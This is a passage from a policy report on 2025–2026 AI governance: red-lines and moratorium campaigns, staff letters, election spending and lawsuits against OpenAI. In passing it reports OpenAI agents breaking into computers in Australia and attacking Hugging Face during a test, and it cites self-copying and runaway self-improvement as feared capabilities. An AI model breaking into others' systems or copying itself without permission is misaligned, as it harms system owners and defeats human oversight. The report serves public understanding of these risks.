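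The administration also showed little interest in working with China, its main rival. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in the week before the accord, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump played down the agreement on 29 September, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" and arguing that America was ahead. But a lead over China is little protection against accidents, because an agent built in one country can break into computers in another, as OpenAI's had done in Australia.

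## September 2025 to December 2026: from red lines to demands for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, the day Trump and six company leaders signed their accord, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded an immediate global halt to frontier AI. A year earlier, many campaigners had asked only for a treaty banning a short list of dangerous uses and capabilities.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

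The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. A red line is a use or capability of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. The signatories asked governments to agree on these limits and have them working, with robust enforcement, "by the end of 2026". Two non-profits, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), run the campaign. At the launch, CeSIA (2025) argued that only an international agreement could make AI development safe.

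More than 200 prominent people and organisations signed at the start, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*. The campaign now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and eleven former heads of state and ministers. Senior staff at companies that the red lines would bind also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Some rights groups signed too, including Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the 2023 letter against the closed summit at Bletchley.

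The signatories left the list of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but the organisers give examples. Some are uses of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and others are capabilities, such as a model copying itself without permission. A ban on a use works much like other criminal or military law, because a person or a state has to break it. Capability bans are harder to apply because someone must test a model to find out whether it has the banned capability.

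The signatories wanted a working agreement by about the end of 2026, but the organisers' timetable was less ambitious. They hoped that by then the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a statement launching them.

Within six months the organisers had talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. The same six dangers came up at each workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This consistency is encouraging but only weak evidence of what states would sign, because people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to support them.

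By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for international red lines on 7 September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). But two weeks later, exactly a year after Ressa's announcement, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would take no part in a "globalist scheme" for AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That timetable ends almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

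### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and stronger statement. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until it was "reliably safe and controllable" and had public support, according to the institute's announcement. They did not address the demand to any particular government.

Fortune (2025) listed an unusual mix of signatories, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am, Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer. More than 1,000 other people had signed. According to The Decoder, Stuart Russell described the proposal as a safety requirement rather than a moratorium "in the usual sense". That description is reasonable, because the statement concerned systems that did not yet exist and allowed companies to keep selling their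 existing ones, though it had no end date. The institute's 2023 letter had asked laboratories for a six-month pause in work they were already doing.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, objected that the signatories had not explained how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Eleven months later, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, which partly supports Alexander's view, although there is no evidence that the statement caused the bill. The bill's definition of "precursor" systems drew the sort of criticism Ball had made.

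### Unions, churches and children's groups

In March 2026 a broader coalition announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It sets out 34 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting the human experience, preserving human agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. Dawn reported that the coalition presented the declaration as pushback against Silicon Valley's reckless deployment of AI.

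More than 40 organisations endorsed the declaration, including the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Such a coalition can lobby both parties and makes it harder to dismiss AI safety as a cause of the left or of a few worried computer scientists. But a principle such as keeping humans in charge does not specify which systems to restrict, and a teachers' union and a conservative family group may well want different laws. Congress had not enacted the principles by early December.

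The children's coalition made more specific demands. On 6 July 2026, just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, more than 50 organisations and experts asked governments to adopt ten measures, according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026). 5Rights coordinated the statement, and the signatories included Amnesty International. They wanted companies to prove that a system affecting children was safe before selling it. They also wanted bans on designs that manipulate children or make them dependent, and an end to the commercial exploitation of children's images, voices and school records.

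The proof-of-safety requirement could cover much more than its title suggests. Children use general chatbots, so "systems affecting children" might include most consumer AI, and companies would then need approval even for products that adults mainly use. The coalition argued that it was asking governments to carry out duties they had already accepted under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It also cited a consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries. Their most common concern, named by 68%, was algorithms spreading fake information, which ranked above anything resembling a loss of control over AI.

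5Rights later counted more than 120 supporters and reported that leaders at the Geneva meeting had recommitted to protecting children's rights. This pledge only renewed earlier ones and fell well short of requiring approval before sale.

Popular online creators then joined the campaign for a slowdown. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks the public to sign in support of "a global slowdown through international agreements". The creators involved, including the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober, together claim more than 300 million subscribers, a figure that indicates how many people the campaign can reach rather than how many support it. The Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

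### Staff ask for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, company employees told the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacked the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked it to support an international effort to develop them. They were especially worried about AI systems designing their successors faster than people could understand or control. Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

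The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the ability to arrange one with outside support. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) names senior signatories including Dario Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

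A launch-day copy of the signature list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, and the total later reached 1,386. On the first day 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed publicly. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, was one of the two non-profits that helped organise the letter.

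A week later the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the staff and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*), which was more than they had requested. In September Amodei himself called for a slowdown, but the White House accord did not create the international effort that the staff wanted.

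### The September call for a moratorium

The civil society groups took the companies' new position as an admission that developers needed to slow down. Yet after each warning, the groups wrote, developers returned to faster development. *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their statement. It comes from Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian free-expression group that had signed the red lines call a year earlier. IFEX is an international network of such groups.

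The statement defines frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous AI models" with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans". The signatories made separate demands of three groups:

- Governments should impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier models, and start negotiating a binding international agreement.
- AI companies should immediately stop developing, deploying and selling these models, and cooperate fully with independent regulators and assessors.
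- Investors should pause their financing of frontier AI, disclose how much they have at stake, and press the companies they own to stop.

This goes much further than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Read literally, the demand to stop "deployment" would require companies to withdraw models that people already use, including the leading chatbots.

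The appeal to investors is new, and its practical advantage is that a pension fund can stop buying shares without waiting for a treaty. But a fund that sells its shares usually sells them to another investor, so the company loses money only if enough investors refuse to provide new capital. Disclosure would cost investors less, and the public would learn who profits from the race.

The moratorium would last until the world had met five conditions. The table sets out each one beside an earlier proposal that resembles it.

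| Condition | What it would require | Earlier proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight and certification | Tests against international safety and human rights standards before release, with working means of containment and shutdown | Testing and shutdown duties in California's vetoed SB 1047 |
| Transparency on safety | Companies disclose spending on AI development and on safety, serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and corrections | The safety reports promised to the White House in 2023 |
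| Human rights and environmental due diligence | Companies find and prevent harm throughout the AI supply chain, with civil and criminal liability for firms and executives | Khandhadai's 2025 proposal for a law on companies and investors |
| Prohibition of dangerous capabilities | Governments ban systems that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that outruns containment | The red lines call |
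| Strict controls in critical sectors | Limits on AI in areas such as health and finance | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses |

Companies could meet the second condition within weeks, since they already know what they spend. Doing so would also help settle whether safety's share of their budgets has fallen, which outsiders can't determine now. The first condition would probably take years because it depends on internationally agreed standards. Even the European Union, whose members are all bound by the same law, failed to finish technical standards for its AI Act in time. An "immediate" moratorium with these conditions would therefore last a long time unless governments accepted provisional standards.

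No government had imposed the moratorium by early December. In November, participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, but this was not a call for a halt.

### What the rights groups adopted and what they kept

Before Bletchley, many rights groups had complained that governments worried too much about speculative dangers. The 2026 signatories wrote that experts warn of "an existential threat to humanity". The next day, one of the call's publishers ran an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. Campaigners on catastrophic risk had used this language and demanded a moratorium for years.

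The rights groups kept their earlier concerns. They wrote that "the harms are already here" and listed mass fraud, surveillance, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth. They had worked on labour rights, racial and gender justice, education, the environment and civil liberties, and the third and fifth conditions come mostly from that work. A company could fail both conditions even if its model posed no danger of extinction.

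Some of these groups had demanded a halt to one military use of AI before the much broader September call to stop a whole class of models. In June, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Access Now published the same statement, in which the signatories raised the Israeli government's use of technology companies' services in Gaza. The September signatories linked to the statement as an example of their earlier warnings. The Elders' March declaration had also objected that militaries were putting commercial AI into weapons prematurely.

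Only some rights groups have called for a moratorium. The figure in the publisher's headline, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, includes individuals as well as organisations. By comparison, 127 organisations had signed the 2025 statement against weakening EU digital law. Three days after the September call, another group of academics, technologists and civil society organisations published MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*. They asked for inclusive, coordinated work on transparency, oversight and accountability.

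*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared the human rights letter with *Pacing the Frontier* and two appeals for independent evaluation. All four sets of signatories wanted independent oversight and were responding to the speed of AI development. The public campaign had grown much wider, but few people had signed more than one of the four, and Pielemeier concluded that the field lacked coordination. He has an interest in better coordination because he directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the human rights letter. Readers can still easily check the overlap in the signatory lists.

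### Can anyone trust the companies' warnings?

Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, accepted that AI was dangerous but rejected the companies' advice on how to respond. "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," she wrote in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and affected communities, hold companies liable for past harm, and prevent future harm.

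Her position is more consistent than it may sound, because a developer that calls its product dangerous may be both telling the truth and advertising the product's power. It may also want rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. However, the evidence for the danger no longer depends on the developers' claims, because Hugging Face itself detected the attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI linked the attack to a test.

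Greer also warned lawmakers not to undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. This differs from the September call. A moratorium on every model with the potential for widespread harm would include powerful open models, and a certification system after the moratorium might suit rich companies best. Exempting open models would avoid restricting them, but the moratorium would then not cover systems that nobody can recall after release.

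On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic, the company most closely associated with safety warnings, "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral pause pledge. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

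The statement judges one company and proposes no policy, which may be why people with opposite aims could sign it. It appeared the day before Anthropic's shares were listed, when investors were likely to notice, and twelve days before the company announced its training delay. But if Anthropic is unsafe because it races while warning about the race, the same objection applies to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have also supported slowing down.

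Bengio had already urged safety-minded staff to leave these companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), published on 8 October. The case for leaving is that careful people lend the companies skill and credibility without being able to stop them. OpenAI reportedly refused to monitor its models more closely despite warnings from staff, which supports that view.

Leaving has drawbacks. The public learned about the computing power refused at OpenAI, the shortened tests and the ignored warnings because people inside the companies talked. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted attention because more than a thousand current employees signed it. If the most worried staff all resigned, they could speak more freely for a while, but within a year they would know little about the newest models. Bengio's advice is strongest for someone whose work mainly makes models more capable,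 and weakest for someone who can still delay or report an unsafe release.

### Reform, resilience and a citizens' assembly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan prefer a different response. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its raw capabilities. They also don't assume that automated AI research will lead to superintelligence. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

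A moratorium would be meant to stop anyone from building, for example, an AI system that finds flaws in hospital software. A policy of resilience would have hospitals fix their software faster, keep backups and practise working without computers. Those measures also help against human hackers and against already released models, whose release a moratorium can't undo. They are less useful against a system that escapes human control and adapts to each defence. The two approaches are compatible, and a delay would give hospitals more time to prepare, but their supporters disagree about which deserves scarce political effort.

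Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, favours citizens' assemblies, in which people selected by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Such an assembly would give the public a way to decide, which several of these texts do not provide. The superintelligence statement would lift its ban only with public support, and the September signatories argued that a few private companies should not decide how much danger the public must accept. Assembly members can question experts for weeks, whereas an opinion poll records what people think before they have heard the arguments. But one country's assembly has no authority over another country's laboratories, and the organisers' choice of experts could influence the result.

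### Could inspectors enforce a moratorium?

Without verification, a moratorium would mainly restrain those who honored it. Experts quoted by Nolan said companies therefore want neutral, government-backed checks that apply the same rules to everyone at the same time. Some suggested a deal similar to nuclear arms agreements.

Outsiders can observe some of the activities covered by the September call much more easily than others. Anyone can tell whether a company is selling a model. Investors in listed companies leave public records, though private financing is harder to follow. Large training runs need data centres with many specialised chips, which inspectors could visit. Research is the hardest to police, because a small team can improve a training method on computers that also do permitted work.

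A partly enforced moratorium could be worse than none. If inspectors could stop sales but not research, companies would have a reason to keep building stronger models for internal use, and those are the models outsiders know least about. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

The red lines organisers propose an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with national governments licensing developers and punishing violations. They point out that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. AI models would be harder to control because, unlike chemical weapons, they can be copied onto a hard drive. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, a weaker precedent because it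 has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it.

Ball and Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, raised the opposite concern, arguing that a superintelligence ban would require a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Mowshowitz replied in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that there are other choices besides such an organisation and rapid development. The organisers' plan supports him to some extent, since its international body would only verify compliance. The concern is more reasonable for a ban that has to last for decades, because if chips keep getting cheaper and training methods more efficient, inspectors will have to watch more and more ordinary computers to enforce it.

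### Would China stop, and would the United States?

Many opponents believe that a pause would give China the lead. This is a good argument against a long, unconditional American pause, but the campaigners asked for a global one. Organisations in China have also shown some interest in limits. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the developer Z.ai signed the red lines call. *Why we need a global AI moratorium*, a campaign page, quotes China's former UN ambassador Zhang Jun on the need to be able "to press the pause button at critical moments".

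None of this shows that the Chinese government would accept inspectors in its data centres. Z.ai's signature is particularly weak evidence, because the company, then called Zhipu, promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and had not done so by the end of 2025. Still, China's refusal of international control is only a prediction, and the clearest recent refusal came from Trump, as stated US policy.

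The red lines organisers note that smaller states and civil society produced the 1997 treaty banning landmines without the largest military powers. That approach would work badly for an AI moratorium. Each country that gives up landmines reduces the number in the world, but a moratorium signed by a hundred countries without frontier developers would stop almost no frontier development. The strongest tool for such countries would be a ban on sales. If the European Union refused to admit uncertified models, for example, developers would lose a large market but could keep building for the rest of the world.

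### Definition and lost benefits

The September definition is too loose to enforce because "potential to cause severe or widespread harm" requires a judgement about what people might do with a model. The signatories say that AI already enables mass fraud, so even a modest model that writes convincing scam messages could qualify. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which an engineer can calculate before training begins, but a computing threshold would miss a small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. Governments would probably need both a threshold and tests for particular dangers.

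Alexander's defence of consensus statements applies less well here. Campaigners can reasonably leave the definition of superintelligence to later negotiations while nobody has built it, but a government can't order companies to stop immediately without telling them which models to switch off.

Even a precisely defined limit needs someone independent to judge whether it has been crossed. The red lines organisers cite OpenAI's safety framework as an example of a working limit, because it calls for halting further development above a "critical" level of hacking ability until adequate safeguards exist. After the Hugging Face attack, several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed that level. OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had when Nolan reported this in late July. The company had restricted access to the prototype, but outsiders couldn't establish whether its own rule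 required more.

The remaining objection is that restricting AI would mean losing benefits such as new medicines, better software and cheaper services. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, the data scientist Gabriel Wang replies that clear limits are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse. His reply answers the objection to red lines, which would leave most AI alone, but not to a moratorium, which would stop useful models along with harmful ones.

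Whether a halt is worth the loss depends on how large the danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of new frontier models would save a million lives and that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. A one-year halt would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% can easily believe a halt would do so, but a reduction that large is impossible if the chance is only 0.01% to begin with.

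The loss also depends on whether training or deployment stops. Hospitals and schools would keep their current tools and miss only the improvements if training of stronger models stopped, but they would lose the tools themselves if deployment stopped. A halt to deployment would be especially hard to defend in poorer countries that are still trying to gain access to AI. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for shared regional pools of computing power as well as human control of frontier models. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Governments could combine those aims with a limit on frontier training, but hardly with the ban on deployment that the September signatories demanded.

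## August 2025 to December 2026: election spending, public opinion and lawsuits

In August 2025, AI executives and investors launched a group to influence the November 2026 US congressional elections. Supporters of stricter AI rules set up their own groups and eventually spent more.

### Money on both sides

The industry group, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched as a $100 million network and promised to oppose "policies that stifle innovation". It wants a single, light national law that overrides state AI laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna jointly gave another $25 million.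 Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped found the group.

The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who want regulation, and supporting friendly ones in both parties. If the method works, most politicians give way without the group spending anything against them. The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed.

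Public First, the largest network on the other side, has a similar structure, with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. It is tied to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focus on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and teachers' unions. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together.

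| Network | Aim | Reported sums |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one federal law | About $100 million announced at launch, about $28 million spent by mid-October 2026 |
| Public First | Binding safeguards, with support in both parties | More than $80 million raised by the end of June, by its nonprofit's own count |
| Guardrails Alliance | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | $1.65 million in new donations in October, $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates |
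| Tomorrow Together | Defeat candidates seen as close to the industry | $4 million in announced spending |

Gage found that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, including $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that counted $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The safety side therefore outspent the industry side in this election, at least through super PACs, contrary to the complaint that industry money drowned it out.

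Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Brockman had withdrawn a second $25 million donation to the network after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Employees had rarely influenced their company's leaders so directly. The donation was nearly as large as everything the network had spent by then.

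### Does company money count as civil society?

Civil society usually means organisations outside government and business, so it is debatable whether Public First belongs to it. The case for including it is that its central body is a nonprofit with donors other than Anthropic, which had provided about a quarter of the $80 million the nonprofit reported in June. Employees are also citizens, and a researcher who pays for a campaign to regulate her own employer may well be acting against her financial interest. Few people would exclude unions from civil society for having interests of their own.

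Anthropic says the nonprofit cannot use either donation to influence a candidate's election. Anthropic (2026) described the money as support for public education and policy work. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first donation as help for a group backing candidates. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a gift for education can free up other money for elections. If a group plans to spend $40 million on each, a $20 million gift for education lets it move $20 million from other donors into elections.

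The case against is that Anthropic sells AI, and the rules it supports would also bind its competitors. Sledge treats both networks as industry money. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, suspects that AI leaders who ask for regulation want very little of it. Judging by legal form is also awkward, because Build American AI is a nonprofit too, and few people would call it civil society.

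A better test is whether a group could survive without its corporate donor and would oppose that donor when they disagreed. Guardrails Alliance has a stronger claim than Public First because it has union money. Public First's claim would be much stronger if it backed a general pause, which Anthropic's chief executive opposes.

### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. An early advertisement against him said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026).

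The network spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Sledge calculated that the two sides together spent $21.3 million on him, more than two-fifths of all their spending on primaries. That leaves roughly $13 million spent in his favour, which matches NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, though Stan put it at about $15 million. On 23 June, Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

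Leading the Future had helped to defeat one supporter of AI regulation, but Lasher, whom voters chose instead, also supported it. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He also had advantages unrelated to AI, since he had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and was Nadler's preferred successor.

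Some of Bores's supporters argue that the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). This fits a March poll that put Bores at 20%, a point ahead of Lasher, when the network had spent $1.95 million on attack ads and the pro-safety side only about $600,000 on supporting him (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). But the poll came from Public First Action, which wanted him to win, and much of his later support may have come from the millions spent on his behalf.

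The Fairshake method depends on frightening other politicians, so Bores's defeat alone is a poor measure of whether it works. In Utah, the White House had pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his state Senate race on the same day Bores lost. By October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, nobody can count the politicians who quietly decided to avoid the subject.

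### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Its most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called "Data Center Darline".

The Democrats that Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will take the San Francisco seat long held by Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047. All ten candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Nine of them were Republicans.

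Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to the Democrats. One Florida race supports this warning: Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer, and Moskowitz won. If AI money or AI policy had decided these contests, the Republicans backed by safety groups should have done better.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated had records favourable to the AI industry. This figure is much less informative without the same share for Republicans who kept their seats, because Republicans in Congress generally scored as supporters of data centres and any large Republican defeat would have removed many supporters.

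Local ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted on data centres alone. Of 41 measures, voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in the places that passed restrictions. But many people worried about electricity bills and water, and a company could satisfy them with a quieter, more efficient building without testing its models any better.

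Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided votes outside some local contests, but that the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely. He expected Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. His forecast assumes that President Trump would sign it.

### What the polls measured

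*What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) described the election as a rebuke to the technology industry. Others thought AI had barely mattered. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites polls that each side could use, and *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected more polls before the vote. Campaigners tend to prefer the two polls that asked about policy in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026).

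| Poll | Who answered, and when | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Voters, October 2026 | Most important issue in deciding their vote, free choice | AI or data centres: under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Voters, October 2026 | "The most important problem facing the US today" | AI: 3% |
| NBC News | Voters, October 2026 | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
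| Cygnal, a Republican pollster | Voters, after the election | What drove their vote | AI: 1%, the lowest of the options |
| NBC exit poll | People who voted in November 2026 | How much AI and data centres affected their vote | Crucial or major factor: 56% |
| Wall Street Journal | Americans, cited in October 2026 | Immediate federal regulation of AI | In favour: 57% |
| Wall Street Journal | Americans, cited in October 2026 | Pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | In favour: 63% |
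| Quinnipiac | Americans, cited in October 2026 | Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | In favour: 86% |

The results look contradictory mainly because the questions differ. A voter who worries about both food prices and AI will probably name food prices when asked for a single issue, but can call both major factors in an exit poll that rates each issue separately. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill counted the same as someone who feared human extinction.

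The Wall Street Journal's 63% figure is a weak basis for claiming that most Americans want a moratorium on frontier AI. As Austin reports it, the question covered data centres as well as AI development, and it included a reason for the pause but no drawback. The pause also got more support than immediate federal regulation, which is odd because enforcing a pause would require some regulation. Austin gives neither the full wording nor the sample sizes, so it is hard to tell whether the six-point gap is meaningful. The Quinnipiac question is better because it mentions slower development, but people who approve of "safety standards" may mean anything from a voluntary code to a licence.

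These polls support the claim that politicians could regulate AI without angering most voters, but they are much weaker evidence that voters would punish a politician who didn't. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that small groups of intensely committed voters can matter more than a large majority with mild opinions. If 3% of voters chose a candidate purely on AI, and two-thirds of them favoured the one who wanted regulation, she would gain one percentage point on her opponent, which would decide only a very close race.

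The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of key battleground races, according to Hashim and colleagues. But Reason notes that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them.

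### Suing over harm

Several plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over its safety decisions. In February 2026, an 18-year-old who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT months earlier killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. By late November, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over the shooting, CIVICUS reported. The provincial government is one of the plaintiffs.

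The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems flagged the account and its staff reviewed and banned it. The plaintiffs allege that some staff recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold at the time for referral to the police. It has since changed its criteria and says it would now report the same activity.

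The cases may depend on whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn others. American courts do not usually hold people liable for failing to prevent a stranger's crime. The main exceptions involve a special relationship, such as a therapist's with a patient who threatens a particular person. A company that reviews a user's messages knows more about the user than a stranger would, but it does not have a therapist's relationship with them. A ruling that OpenAI had no such duty would not mean that it had acted carefully.

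Families had already brought wrongful-death claims over chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility. In an earlier case, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that most of a mother's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's death could proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Settlements compensate families sooner, but they leave the legal question undecided and usually keep much of the evidence from the public.

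In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that the states followed the consumer-protection approach used in New Mexico's case against Meta. The states also challenge what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety. A state can try to prove that a company misled its customers without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, which avoids some of the difficulty of a wrongful-death case. Florida had sued OpenAI separately, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised the lawsuit in his election campaign.

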